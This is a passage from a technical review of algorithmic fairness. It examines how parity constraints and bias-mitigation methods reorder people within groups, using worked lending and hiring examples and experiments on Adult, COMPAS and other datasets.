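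Allowing lotteries would not get the strongest applicants loans either. With a hundred people at each of these levels, a rule that uses no lottery and treats everyone at a level alike would gain at most 60. The bank could gain 70 by lending to everyone in A at 0.5 and 0.6, to a random half of those in A at 0.8, and in B only to those at 0.6. It would still refuse everyone in A with a 0.9 chance of repaying.

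Baumann and colleagues proved the general result. Call the required precision t. In the example, the bank gains t − 0.4 per loan on average, so once t is fixed it wants to make as many loans as possible. How it does this depends on the group's base rate:

- If t is above the base rate, the bank starts with the best applicant and works down until the average has fallen to t.
- If t is below the base rate, the bank starts with the worst applicant and works up until the average has risen to t.

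In the second case, the bank lends only to people below the cut-off. Baumann and colleagues call this reverse ranking the "extreme form" of within-group unfairness.

Whether the bank sets a ceiling depends partly on the sizes of the groups. In simulations by Baumann and colleagues, a bank gains 7 from a loan that is repaid and loses 3 on a default. The average chance of repaying is about 0.4 in the disadvantaged group and 0.6 in the advantaged one. When the groups are equally large, the bank requires a minimum chance of 0.44 in the disadvantaged group and 0.08 in the advantaged one. It therefore still selects the applicants most likely to repay in each group, although the disadvantaged group faces the stricter standard. When the advantaged group is only a tenth as large, the bank lends to its members only if their chance is below 0.84, which shuts out roughly the best 12% of the group. It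 does so because turning away good applicants in a small group costs it less than raising the standard in a large one.

The reversal did not occur when Baumann and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS. They weighed wrongful detention against wrongful release in three ways, and for each they found the best rule under predictive parity and the best rule under the equivalent condition for released defendants. All six rules detained the riskiest defendants in each racial group. They add that if the non-white group had been much smaller, one of the best rules would have released that group's highest-risk members. The reversal therefore requires base rates that differ enough and a group small enough that poor decisions about its members have little effect on the overall result.

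However, if a bank must make a fixed number of loans and the common precision is also fixed, every selection that meets both conditions brings in the same total. The bank then has no financial reason to follow or reverse its ranking.

Ceilings can also be optimal under other fairness rules. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, let the benefit of selection depend on the person's actual condition. For example, a treatment might save sick patients and harm healthy ones. They require the average benefit to be similar in two groups and search for the rules that are best for the decision-maker. For most levels of fairness, the best rule in their simulation treats the patients most likely to be sick in one group and those least likely to be sick in the other, because withholding treatment from those who need it most lowers the better-off group's average.

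They prove that the best compromise between an institution's interest and any single measure of this kind, including predictive parity, always sets a minimum or a maximum score in each group. When the measure is a group's average benefit, only minimum scores are optimal if selection helps everyone on average, or harms everyone on average. Statistical parity meets this condition because it counts each selection as the same benefit, so the institution still selects the highest scorers in each group, even if it only has to narrow the gap in selection rates partway.

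### Sufficiency breaks the order in all groups but one

Under sufficiency, the groups have a common precision, t, and a common share of qualified people among the rejected, f. A group's base rate is the average of t and f, weighted by how many members the bank selects and rejects. The share it selects therefore has to be

(base rate − f) / (t − f).

A cut-off usually can't produce both t and this share. Suppose group A has four applicants, with chances of repaying of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bank lends to the top two. The average chance is 0.8 among those it accepts and 0.2 among those it rejects. Group B has nine applicants, three with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and six with a chance of 0.1. If the bank lends to B's top three, the average is again 0.8 among those it accepts, but only 0.1 among those it rejects.

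To match A, the bank must select (0.333 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 22% of B, or two people out of nine, with an average of 0.8. It can lend to the applicants at 0.9 and 0.7 and refuse the one at 0.8, which leaves the rejected applicants with an average of (0.8 + 6 × 0.1) / 7 = 0.2. Alternatively, it can give each of the top three a two-thirds chance of a loan. Either way, it has to reject someone from B who is good enough for a loan, so that the people it rejects in B have the same average as those it rejects in A.

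Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule under sufficiency breaks the order in every group except one. In the ordinary case, where borrowers are better risks than the people the bank rejects, the exception is the group whose own cut-off leaves the largest share of qualified people among those rejected, as with group A. In every other group, the rule has to reject some members above the cut-off to match that share. The proof excludes the case where the groups' cut-offs happen to produce the same two rates, which would preserve the order in every group. With more groups, the departures from the ranking tend to grow, and there may be no rule that satisfies sufficiency.

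The violation can be small. In the example, the applicant at 0.8 is rejected while one at 0.7 is selected, which is much milder than excluding A's two best applicants under predictive parity.

### Equalized odds and lotteries

In the earlier equalized odds example, the bank has to lower A's true positive rate from 80% to B's 50% while keeping the false positive rate at 10%.

Hardt and colleagues do this with two cut-offs. Suppose a strict cut-off in A accepts 40% of qualified applicants and 5% of unqualified ones, and a lenient one accepts 90% and 30%. The bank accepts everyone above the strict cut-off and refuses everyone below the lenient one. Applicants in between get a loan with a probability of 20%. The two rates then come out as required:

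- true positive rate: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%
- false positive rate: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

The lottery breaks the order only among A's applicants between the two cut-offs. Applicants above both cut-offs are always selected, and those below both never are. Replacing the lottery with a less arbitrary rule would not let the bank keep the whole order. That would take a single cut-off, and a single cut-off that selected 50% of A's qualified applicants would have a false positive rate below the required 10%. Equalized odds therefore requires the bank to select less accurately in A than it could.

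Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this. The group with the worst predictions limits the bank's performance in every group, so the bank has a reason to collect better data on that group. Until it does, applicants in A bear part of the burden.

A cruder version of the method is harder on strong applicants. If the bank has only yes-or-no predictions, or ignores its scores when adjusting those predictions, it has to choose at random which decisions to change. *Reranking individuals* points out that a person with a very high score can then lose a place while someone in the same group with a very low score gains one, and that another run of the program may pick different people. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, object that applicants may find any lottery of this kind capricious and, if they can apply again, may keep trying until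 they win.

### Withholding information to keep scores calibrated

Chance also affects selection when an institution wants calibrated scores. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that such scores generally cannot equalize both kinds of error between groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked whether calibrated scores could equalize one kind. They measured errors using the scores themselves, so the false positive rate is the average score among people who turn out to be unqualified.

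Suppose the average score among unqualified members is 0.40 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and the bank cannot improve its scores for A. To equalize the averages, it has to make B's scores less informative. B's base rate is 60%, so the bank picks a third of B's members at random and gives each of them a score of 0.60, regardless of their records. The average for B's unqualified members becomes 2/3 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.40, the same as in A. The scores stay calibrated because 60% of a random selection from B will repay.

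An applicant in B whose proper score was 0.95 may now rank below one with a score of 0.70, and an applicant whose proper score was 0.20 may rank above one with 0.50, with no benefit to anyone in A.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method can achieve lower error rates. For a group with a given base rate, the two error rates of a calibrated score rise and fall together, so when the bank fixes one, it also fixes the other. The method works only if A's error is no larger than B's would be if everyone in B received B's base rate as their score. Pleiss and colleagues find their solution unsatisfactory because few doctors or judges would accept withholding information about people on a coin toss. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

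The proof concerns error rates, however, and the bank could reach them by merging neighbouring scores in B instead of drawing at random. For example, it could give everyone between 0.50 and 0.70 the average repayment rate of that band. Merged scores are still calibrated, and the bank can widen the bands until B's error rate matches A's. Merging creates ties between stronger and weaker members of B, but it never ranks a weaker member above a stronger one.

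### Models that cannot see the group

So far, the bank has known each applicant's group. Many institutions cannot or are not allowed to look this up, partly because the law often restricts separate cut-offs. A common response is to use group membership to train the model, so that its selections come out roughly equal, but to withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show how this can disturb the ranking within groups.

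The simulation included 2,000 job candidates, about half of them women. The women had about 5 years of work experience on average, and the men about 11. Past employers had hired on experience alone. The data also recorded hair length, which had no effect on hiring but tended to be greater among the women. An ordinary model learned to hire on experience. It matched past decisions in 96% of cases, but it hired women at 26% of the rate for men.

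Lipton and colleagues then trained a model to equalize the hiring rates without using anyone's sex when it made decisions. It could not apply a lower cut-off to women, so it favored applicants with long hair. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, and accuracy fell to 74%. The model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom employers would have hired in the past, and hired some men with little experience because their hair was long.

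Suppose the model treats 5 cm of hair as equivalent to two years of experience. A woman with 12 years of experience and 5 cm of hair scores 14, and a woman with 8 years and 25 cm scores 18. The less experienced woman now ranks higher, although both belong to the group that the rule was supposed to help. A separate cut-off for women would have selected the more experienced woman first. The employer could also have set that cut-off no higher than the original one, so that no woman lost a job because of the change.

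Lipton and colleagues prove that the group-blind approach can never be more accurate than group-specific thresholds that select the same share of each group. As with statistical parity, this is because taking the most qualified members is the most accurate way to select any given share of a group.

Hair length is an extreme example because it has nothing to do with the job. In real data, features such as occupation or working hours may carry information about both a person's group and their qualifications, so it is harder to say which part of their influence is legitimate. The problem also depends on how well the other features predict group membership. If they predict it perfectly, a flexible enough model can apply a separate cut-off to each group, which preserves the order within each group. The model favours people who resemble the typical member of the disadvantaged group when the features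 predict membership only roughly. Institutions have a reason to collect data such as hair length, since features that predict group membership make parity easier to reach.

Wilms and Heitz found a real model that came close to applying separate cut-offs. On Adult, they ran an existing method that balances accuracy against the gap in selection rates without access to the person's sex. When the gap was down to 5 percentage points, the model was in effect using a lower cut-off for one sex than for the other. The cut-offs were blurred, so that among people of the same sex with similar estimated chances, some received the favourable label and others didn't. Some of this blurring was already there when the model was optimised only for accuracy, so the lack of access to sex does not explain all of it. Wilms and Heitz present this as a single example and leave the question of how common it is to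 later research.

### Outcomes that move back and forth as parity tightens

Institutions often require only approximate parity, such as selection rates within 10 percentage points of each other. Nachum and Jiang show that as the permitted gap shrinks, a person's outcome can change and then change back, even with group-specific thresholds.

In their main example, half of group 1 has scores below 0.5, and 60% of these people are qualified. Nobody with a score between 0.5 and 0.75 is qualified, and everyone above 0.75 is. In group 2, only people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75 are qualified. Scores are spread evenly in both groups. With 100 people in each, the most accurate cut-offs are as follows:

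| Largest permitted gap in selection rates | Cut-off, group 1 | Cut-off, group 2 | Mistakes among 200 people | Person in group 1 with a score of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.75 | 0.25 | 55 | rejected |
| 25 points | 0 | 0.25 | 70 | accepted |
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75 | rejected |

When the rule allows a wide gap between the groups, the institution can accept only the top quarter of group 1, all of whom are qualified. When the allowed gap is 25 points, it has to accept many more people from group 1, and it does best by accepting the whole group, since most of those at the bottom are qualified. Exact parity then forces it to reject some of group 1 again.

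The institution follows the ranking at each level of tolerance, accepting the people in group 1 with the highest scores. But the scores are poor, because they place people between 0.5 and 0.75 above people who are more likely to be qualified. Nachum and Jiang prove that outcomes under statistical parity or equal opportunity move in only one direction if the scores are as accurate as the data allow and take group membership into account, and if the institution may use lotteries at the cut-offs. Without lotteries, outcomes can move back and forth even when the scores are that accurate.

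They also found the pattern in real data when they trained simple linear models with different tolerances on Adult, COMPAS and records of US communities. In most cases, even the average prediction for a whole group moved back and forth as the tolerance changed. Applying separate cut-offs to an ordinary model's scores also had this effect in most cases. An institution therefore can't always tell a rejected person that they lost their place because parity was too strict, since a stricter rule might have accepted them.

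### When changing the order is justified

All of this assumes that the model's ranking is correct. If the ranking is biased, changing it may improve it. *Reranking individuals* sets out when it does by distinguishing each person's fair probability of a good outcome, meaning their chances without bias, from the score that the best possible model trained on biased data would give them.

Suppose men and women with the same education are equally capable, but discrimination lowers women's scores by 10%. In the paper's example, which uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a man's score is his years of education divided by 50, and a woman's is 90% of that. With a single cut-off of 0.5, a man needs more than 25 years of education and a woman almost 28. Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.45 removes the difference. The order among women doesn't need to change, because the bias lowers all their scores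 by the same proportion and they are still ranked by education.

The theorem generalizes this example. Group-specific thresholds on the biased scores can reproduce every optimal decision based on the fair probabilities if and only if the scores rank the members of each group correctly. An institution therefore has reason to reorder people within a group to correct the bias only when the scores rank them incorrectly, in which case no set of thresholds can fully correct it.

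The second case arises when bias affects some members of a group more than others. Suppose employers underrate mothers but not other women, so that a mother with 20 years of education scores 0.30, while a woman without children who has 18 years of education scores 0.324. If education is the right criterion, the mother should rank higher, but any cut-off that admits her also admits the other woman. Correcting this requires changing the order among women.

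So a method that reorders a group may be correcting a real bias or introducing a new one, and the amount of reordering does not show which. The theorem does not help determine this either, because nobody observes the fair probabilities, and the records contain only outcomes in a world where the bias exists. The theorem also leaves out ordinary errors in the scores, such as those due to a lack of data, which may be another reason to change a ranking.

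To justify changing the order within a group, an institution needs an argument about which members its data underrate. *Reranking individuals* tested bias mitigation methods and found that many of them changed this order, in some cases drastically, without assuming that the data underrate particular members.

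## Experiments with fairness methods on standard datasets

A bank that uses a separate cut-off for each group preserves the ranking within each group, but most published fairness methods work differently. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a survey of 341 studies that lists 212 publications on changing how a model learns and 123 on changing the data it learns from. Only 56 cover adjusting a finished model's outputs, as separate cut-offs do. Changing how a model learns gives everyone a new score, and a parity rule does not keep these scores in their old order within a group.

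Several teams have run fairness methods on public datasets to see what happens to members of the same group. Some teams count the people who swap places with another member of their group, while other teams measure how unequal benefits become. Results that seem to conflict may therefore concern different harms.

### Who gained and who lost on Adult

Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network on the Adult income data, first for accuracy alone and then with a penalty for the gap between the selection rates of men and women. They compared the two models' labels for 16,281 people who were not in the training data. The penalty reduced the gap from 17.0 to 2.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 83.7%.

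| | Women (5,421) | Men (10,860) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label without the penalty | 479 | 2,808 |
| Lost it under the penalty | 13 | 945 |
| Gained one under the penalty | 350 | 86 |
| Positive label with the penalty | 816 | 1,949 |

Kim and colleagues object when one woman drops from a positive to a negative label while another moves the opposite way, because the two have swapped places in the within-group order. Their test does not detect changes in order between people who stay on the same side of the cut-off. Among the women, 13 lost a positive label and 350 gained one, which makes 13 × 350 = 4,550 swapped pairs. Among the men, 945 lost a positive label and 86 gained one, which makes 945 × 86 = 81,270. There was therefore far more swapping among the men, whose selection rate the penalty was pushing down, than among the women it was meant to help.

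Separate cut-offs for women and men would have produced the same selection rates without swapping people within either group. A lower cut-off for women would have added 337 women, and a higher one for men would have removed 859 men. The institution would need to know each person's sex and be allowed to use it.

To compare datasets, Kim and colleagues calculate the share of the disadvantaged group that lost a positive label and the share of the advantaged group that gained one, and report the larger of the two. On Adult, the larger share is the 86 men, or 0.8% of all men. This figure is the "wrong-way share" in the next table, which gives the results for neural networks, including a version with an extra constraint designed to protect the order within groups. The Bank dataset covers 41,188 customers of a bank, some of whom opened a term deposit, and the two groups are people aged 25 to 60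 and everyone else. The law school data record who passed the bar exam.

| | Selection gap without and with parity penalty (points) | Accuracy: no constraint / parity / parity and within-group | Wrong-way share: parity / parity and within-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 17.0, 2.9 | 85.3% / 83.7% / 83.9% | 0.8% / 0.3% |
| Bank (age) | 23.6, 2.9 | 90.4% / 89.9% / 90.5% | 3.3% / 3.2% |
| Law school (race) | 13.1, 3.2 | 85.6% / 81.6% / 80.9% | 6.4% / 4.7% |
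| COMPAS (race) | 16.2, 3.0 | 75.7% / 63.9% / 65.4% | 14.2% / 12.0% |

On COMPAS, about one in seven members of one racial group moved the wrong way. A simpler linear model did slightly worse, at 15.3%. The linear model also produced swaps, although a person can move the wrong way without swapping places with anyone. In one of the two racial groups, at least 13.6% of members lost a positive label and at least 13.6% gained one.

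The wrong-way share was largest where parity reduced accuracy the most, but accuracy is not a reliable warning. When Kim and colleagues required equal opportunity instead of equal selection rates on Bank, the neural network's accuracy rose slightly, from 90.4% to 90.9%, and the gap between the groups shrank. Yet 12.2% of the qualified people in one of the age groups moved the wrong way.

### Training with a within-group constraint

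To protect the order, Kim and colleagues add a term to what the model minimises during training:

prediction error + λ × parity penalty + η × within-group penalty.

The weights λ and η set how much each penalty counts. The within-group penalty grows when the new model gives people different labels than the ordinary model does. The version used for the table counts only changes in the wrong direction, which on Adult are women losing positive labels and men gaining them.

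The constraint reduced the wrong-way share for both the linear model and the neural network on all four datasets. Accuracy rose in six of these eight cases and fell in two, from 81.6% to 80.9% for the neural network on the law school data and from 64.1% to 61.8% for the linear model on COMPAS. A version of the penalty that targets swaps in either direction reduced accuracy more. On COMPAS, it cut the share of swaps from 13.6% to 8.8% but lowered the linear model's accuracy from 64.1% to 59.4%, a large drop for a model that was already much less accurate than the unconstrained one.

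The head count for Adult makes the improvement look less attractive to women:

| | Parity only | Parity and within-group constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Women who lost a positive label | 13 | 18 |
| Women who gained one | 350 | 224 |
| Men who lost one | 945 | 1,178 |
| Men who gained one | 86 | 28 |
| Selection rate, women | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Selection rate, men | 17.9% | 15.3% |

The wrong-way share fell because fewer men gained a positive label. More women lost one than before, and far fewer gained one. The number of pairs of women who swapped places fell slightly, from 4,550 to 4,032, but partly because the constraint lowered the selection rates of both sexes compared with parity alone.

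With equal opportunity, the constraint left the wrong-way share exactly unchanged in five of eight cases. Kim and colleagues trace this to the way they measure violations during training. A model cannot easily learn from a count of people who change sides, because a small change in the scores usually does not change the count. They therefore replace the count with a smooth penalty that depends on how far each person's score is from the cut-off. A model can reduce this penalty by moving a few extreme scores closer to the cut-off without bringing anyone back across it. On the Bank and law school training data, some models had a lower penalty but more violations than the model trained for equal opportunity alone.

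Kim and colleagues also combined the constraint with "massaging", which changes some of the labels in the data before training. On Adult, adding the constraint narrowed the selection gap from 6.9 to 3.7 points and reduced the wrong-way share from 0.9% to 0.3%, with almost no change in accuracy. So a within-group constraint does not always conflict with parity.

### How much seven methods reorder each group

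*Reranking individuals* compares whole rankings, whereas labels reveal only the people who cross a cut-off. It trains a neural network on each of five datasets, applies seven bias mitigation methods from standard software packages, and measures how far each method changes the order within each group. Krco, Laugel and colleagues had argued in *When Mitigating Bias Is Unfair* (2023) that optimising the usual fairness measures does not show whom a method affects within each group. *Reranking individuals* responds by plotting every person's score before and after mitigation.

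Kendall's tau measures how similar the order of two rankings is. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. A value of 0.78 means that 89% of pairs kept their order and 11% swapped. The table gives the disadvantaged group's value first, then the other group's.

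| | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch census | Law school | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.15, 0.53 | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.62, 0.52 | 0.25, 0.22 |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.88, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.81, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.68 |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.85, 0.79 | −0.87, −0.74 | 0.84, 0.79 |

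Learning Fair Representations replaces people's features with new ones that reveal as little as possible about their group. The Disparate Impact Remover edits the training data to weaken the influence of group membership. Adversarial Debiasing trains the model against a second model trained to predict the group, and the Meta Fair Classifier trains for the fairness measure the user picks. The other three methods adjust the ordinary network's outputs but don't change its scores, so their correlation is 1 by construction, even for the equalized odds method, which flips labels at random.

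Learning Fair Representations produced the two most dramatic results in the table, but they are probably the least informative. The researchers used default settings and did no tuning, so the results may reveal little about how the method performs when properly configured. On Adult, it ranked people within each sex essentially at random. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high earner outranks a randomly chosen low earner, was 0.50 among women and 0.51 among men, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.62 across the whole population, so the method's remaining accuracy must have come from ranking men above women. On COMPAS, the method widened the gap in selection rates, which it is meant to narrow, from 38 to 87 percentage points.

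The negative correlations for the Meta Fair Classifier on the law school data also look like a malfunction. The AUC was 0.12, and reversing the scores would raise it to 0.88, the same as for the ordinary network. A swapped label in the software would produce this pattern. *Reranking individuals* mentions the correlations as a sign of how random the effects can be, but reversed scores seem a more likely explanation.

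The methods that retrain the network swapped between about 0.5% and 18% of the pairs in each group, excluding Learning Fair Representations on every dataset and the Meta Fair Classifier on the law school data. Judged by the recorded outcomes, this mostly did not make the rankings worse. The AUC within each group stayed within 0.03 of the original in all but two cases, both in the student data, which cover only 649 people. On Adult, Adversarial Debiasing swapped 11% of the pairs of women and raised the AUC among women from 0.81 to 0.83, so among pairs with one high earner and one low earner, it corrected more mistakes than it introduced. The rank correlation counts both corrections and new mistakes as disagreement with the original.

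### Levelling down

In the same experiments, methods reach similar selection gaps in different ways. *Reranking individuals* reports the overall selection rate and the gap between the sexes. Since about a third of the people in Adult are women, we can estimate the selection rate for each sex from these figures.

| Method, on Adult | Women selected | Men selected | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7% | 33% | 24.7% |
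| Learning Fair Representations | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 6% | 23% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 10% | 19% | 16.1% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 9% | 22% | 17.8% |
| Reject Option Classification | 36% | 41% | 39.3% |
| Equalized odds adjustment | 12% | 17% | 15.1% |
| Separate cut-offs | 16% | 17% | 16.7% |

Learning Fair Representations closes the gap by rejecting almost everybody, a clear case of levelling down. On the Dutch census data it selects everyone, which also leaves no gap. The Disparate Impact Remover narrows the gap on Adult by ten points, but it also selects a slightly smaller share of women. Reject Option Classification, which flips the network's least confident predictions, raises the selection rates of both sexes. The remaining methods select fewer men and more women, which is a transfer rather than levelling down.

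Accuracy hardly reveals whether a model rejects everybody in the Adult dataset. Such a model would classify 76.1% of people correctly, because so few earn more than $50,000, while Learning Fair Representations classifies 76.6% correctly.

Kim and colleagues saw a related problem on the Bank and law school datasets. Their parity penalty sometimes narrowed the gap by moving both groups' selection rates in the same direction, but this stopped when they added the within-group constraint. *Reranking individuals* also cites Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many current methods can make every group worse off.

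How much this matters in practice depends on how the number of selections is set. In these experiments it results from a default cut-off of 0.5. *Reranking individuals* notes that most institutions have a more or less fixed number of places and would move the cut-off after training to fill them. A college that must admit 500 students cannot admit fewer from one group without admitting more from another, but it can still choose worse candidates from both groups. *Reranking individuals* therefore recommends judging methods by the AUC within each group and choosing the cut-offs afterwards. The within-group AUC would have immediately revealed the problem with Learning Fair Representations, which looks respectable when judged by accuracy and selection gaps.

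### Inequality of benefits within groups

Speicher and colleagues used COMPAS to test how evenly benefits are distributed within a group, which the results above don't measure. In their inequality index, a false negative has a benefit of 0. Here that means a person who would not have reoffended but whom the model labelled high risk.

Speicher and colleagues trained logistic regression models with an existing method that brings the false negative rates of white and non-white defendants closer together. The method limits the statistical association between race and how far misclassified defendants are from the model's decision boundary. They started with no limit, tightened it in 20 equal steps, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

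As the limit tightened, inequality between the racial groups fell, and inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality also rose as the limit went from 80% to 60% of its original value. At some settings the constrained model had more total inequality than the unconstrained one.

Inequality among white defendants can rise without any of them losing out to a riskier white defendant. Suppose that 60 of 100 white defendants would not reoffend, and that a model wrongly labels 14 of them high risk and 19 of the other 40 low risk. If the false negative rate is higher among non-white defendants, one way to equalize the rates is to apply a stricter cut-off to white defendants. Suppose that 20 are then wrongly labeled high risk and 15 wrongly labeled low risk. The number of mistakes rises only from 33 to 35 and the ranking stays the same, but the index for white defendants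 rises from 0.15 to 0.19 because more of them have a benefit of 0. Speicher and colleagues do not report whether their models behaved this way, so their experiment is evidence about inequality but not about whether the ranking changed.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026) repeated the measurement with more methods in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*. They compared an ordinary linear classifier with several versions that constrain the gap between groups, and with a method of their own. Their method sets no limit on the gap, but adds a penalty during training when some combinations of group and true outcome have worse losses than the average.

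Dentcheva and Tian used Adult and ACSPublicCoverage, one of the newer census datasets that Ding and colleagues published to replace Adult. The newer data matter because most of the other evidence is old. The law school data come from 1991, Adult from 1994 and the Dutch census from 2001. ACSPublicCoverage records whether people have public health insurance. Dentcheva and Tian trained each model on data from 20,000 people in California, tested it in eight states, including California, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

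Every method that constrained the gap increased within-group inequality, and their own method reduced it:

| Change in within-group inequality, compared with the ordinary classifier | Adult | ACSPublicCoverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dentcheva and Tian's method, groups by sex | −2.6% | −11% |
| Dentcheva and Tian's method, groups by race | −5.4% | −10% |
| Methods that constrain the gap | small increases in every case | increases of less than 0.4% |

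The largest increase that can be calculated from their figures is about 8%, for a method that enforces equalized odds between men and women on Adult. The increases on ACSPublicCoverage are negligible, but the constraints had almost no disparity to correct there. The share of people with coverage ranges only from 36.0% to 39.4% among the ten combinations of sex and race in California, and Dentcheva and Tian note that two of the constrained methods left their classifiers nearly unchanged. These small increases are therefore weak evidence about what happens when groups differ a lot.

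The reductions may also be partly due to the index, which tends to fall when a model approves more people, and Dentcheva and Tian do not report how many people each method selected. Their method had the best F1 score, a measure that combines precision with the true positive rate, in five states. It had the worst in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where far fewer people have coverage. A method that predicts coverage more often would produce this pattern. Still, the experiment shows that narrowing the gap between groups need not increase inequality within them. On Adult with race as the group, the ratio of the lowest true positive rate to the highest rose from 0.74 to 0.88 while within-group inequality fell.

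An earlier comparison suggests that the direction depends on the method and the dataset. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran 12 methods on Adult, COMPAS and 1,000 German credit records. They estimated how each method affected several measures of group parity and individual fairness, and counted a trade-off whenever a method improved one and worsened the other. One of the individual measures, consistency, checks whether people with similar features get similar predictions.

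| Methods out of 12 with a trade-off between the selection gap and consistency | |
|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 4 |
| Adult, by race | 4 |
| COMPAS, by sex | 5 |
| COMPAS, by race | 4 |
| German credit, by sex | 2 |
| German credit, by age | 1 |

Most methods did not show this trade-off on any of the datasets. The count for Adult by sex rose to 7 of 12 with a different individual measure, an inequality index related to the one Speicher and colleagues use. Both measures cover the whole population, and consistency also compares people in different groups, so the counts are at best indirect evidence about treatment within a group. The counts also include methods that made parity worse and individual fairness better.

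### Equally accurate models that disagree

A person can also lose a place because of chance in how a model was trained, such as the random numbers a neural network starts with. Two models that each classify 80 of 100 applicants correctly can disagree on as many as 40 if they make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Long, Hsu and colleagues studied how fairness methods affect disagreement between models in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023). According to Dentcheva and Tian's summary, methods that aim only for group parity and accuracy can make the disagreement worse, and a person's prediction may flip when someone retrains the model with a different random start. Long and colleagues want developers to consider arbitrariness alongside accuracy and parity. This harm is separate from ranking people within a group in the wrong order.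 Two models might each rank a group sensibly, but one could still accept an applicant near the cut-off whom the other rejects, for no reason that anybody could give the applicant.

Multiplicity complicates the other experiments too. If the ordinary network ranks people somewhat differently each time it is trained, part of the reordering after a fairness method comes from retraining. *Reranking individuals* does not compare the ordinary network with a retrained copy of itself, so its correlations do not separate the effect of retraining from that of the fairness method. On the Dutch census data the effect of retraining must be small, because the Disparate Impact Remover kept the correlation at 0.99. It could be larger in the student data, which has few people.

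The 13 women in the Adult experiment give even less reason to blame parity. They are 0.24% of the women in the test data, and retraining from a new random start might well change that many labels even without a fairness penalty. The 12-point fall in accuracy on COMPAS is harder to explain this way, so the method probably does cause the large amount of swapping there.

### Whether the original ranking was right

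In most of these experiments, "worse" means different from what the ordinary model did. This relies on an assumption that Kim and colleagues state openly, that historical bias may separate the groups but does not distort comparisons within a group. They say this assumption needs more debate. If it is wrong, as in the example of employers who underrate mothers, a method that changes the order within a group might be correcting a bias.

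The original model's errors are a simpler reason for doubt. Without a fairness method, the network in *Reranking individuals* had an AUC of 0.81 among the women in Adult, so it ranked about one in five pairs of a high-earning and a low-earning woman in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the 13 women who lost a positive label earned more than $50,000. If most of them did not, removing their labels corrected more errors than it caused.

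On COMPAS, it is unclear what outcome the ranking was based on. Kim and colleagues describe their task as predicting recidivism, but give the two outcomes as "HighScore" and "LowScore". *Reranking individuals* lists "low risk" as the outcome to predict. Both reach about 76% accuracy, while Speicher and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, who predict reoffending, reach between 65% and 67%. The higher figure suggests that the first two teams trained their models to reproduce the risk categories assigned by the COMPAS software rather than to predict new arrests. If so, the large wrong-way share on COMPAS would show only that parity moved the model's predictions away from those categories, not that lower-risk defendants lost out to higher-risk ones of the same race.

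The AUC compares each ranking with recorded outcomes, which avoids treating the first model as the truth but relies on the outcomes being correct. *Reranking individuals* assumes they are, and acknowledges that this assumption fits poorly with statistical parity, because an institution that trusts its labels has less reason to depart from them unless policy or law requires it.

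## Experiments with rankings and recommender systems

Recruiters, search engines and online shops often need an ordered list rather than yes-or-no decisions. People near the top get most of the attention, so a rule that only equalizes selection rates can leave one group at the bottom. Fair ranking methods therefore usually apply a quota to every stretch of the list, such as the top ten and the top twenty. *Reranking individuals* notes that this is stricter than parity in classification, which separate cut-offs for each group can achieve. Each additional quota may push a strong candidate below a weaker one.

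### Six candidates on three pages

Suppose a recruiting website shows two candidates per page. The goal is to get the highest total score on page one, then on page two. The table gives each candidate's page under three rules. A gender quota requires one man and one woman on every page, and a race quota requires one white and one Black candidate.

| Candidate | Score | No quotas | Gender quota | Gender and race quotas |
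|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan, white man | 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, white man | 94 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Carol, white woman | 88 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| David, Black man | 84 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ella, Black woman | 78 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fay, Black woman | 70 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the gender quota alone, Ben falls behind Carol, who has a lower score, but the men and the women each stay in order of score. As with statistical parity, any quota on a single attribute preserves the order within each group, because putting the higher-scoring of two women first improves the list without changing the number of women on any page. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about lists with proportional quotas.

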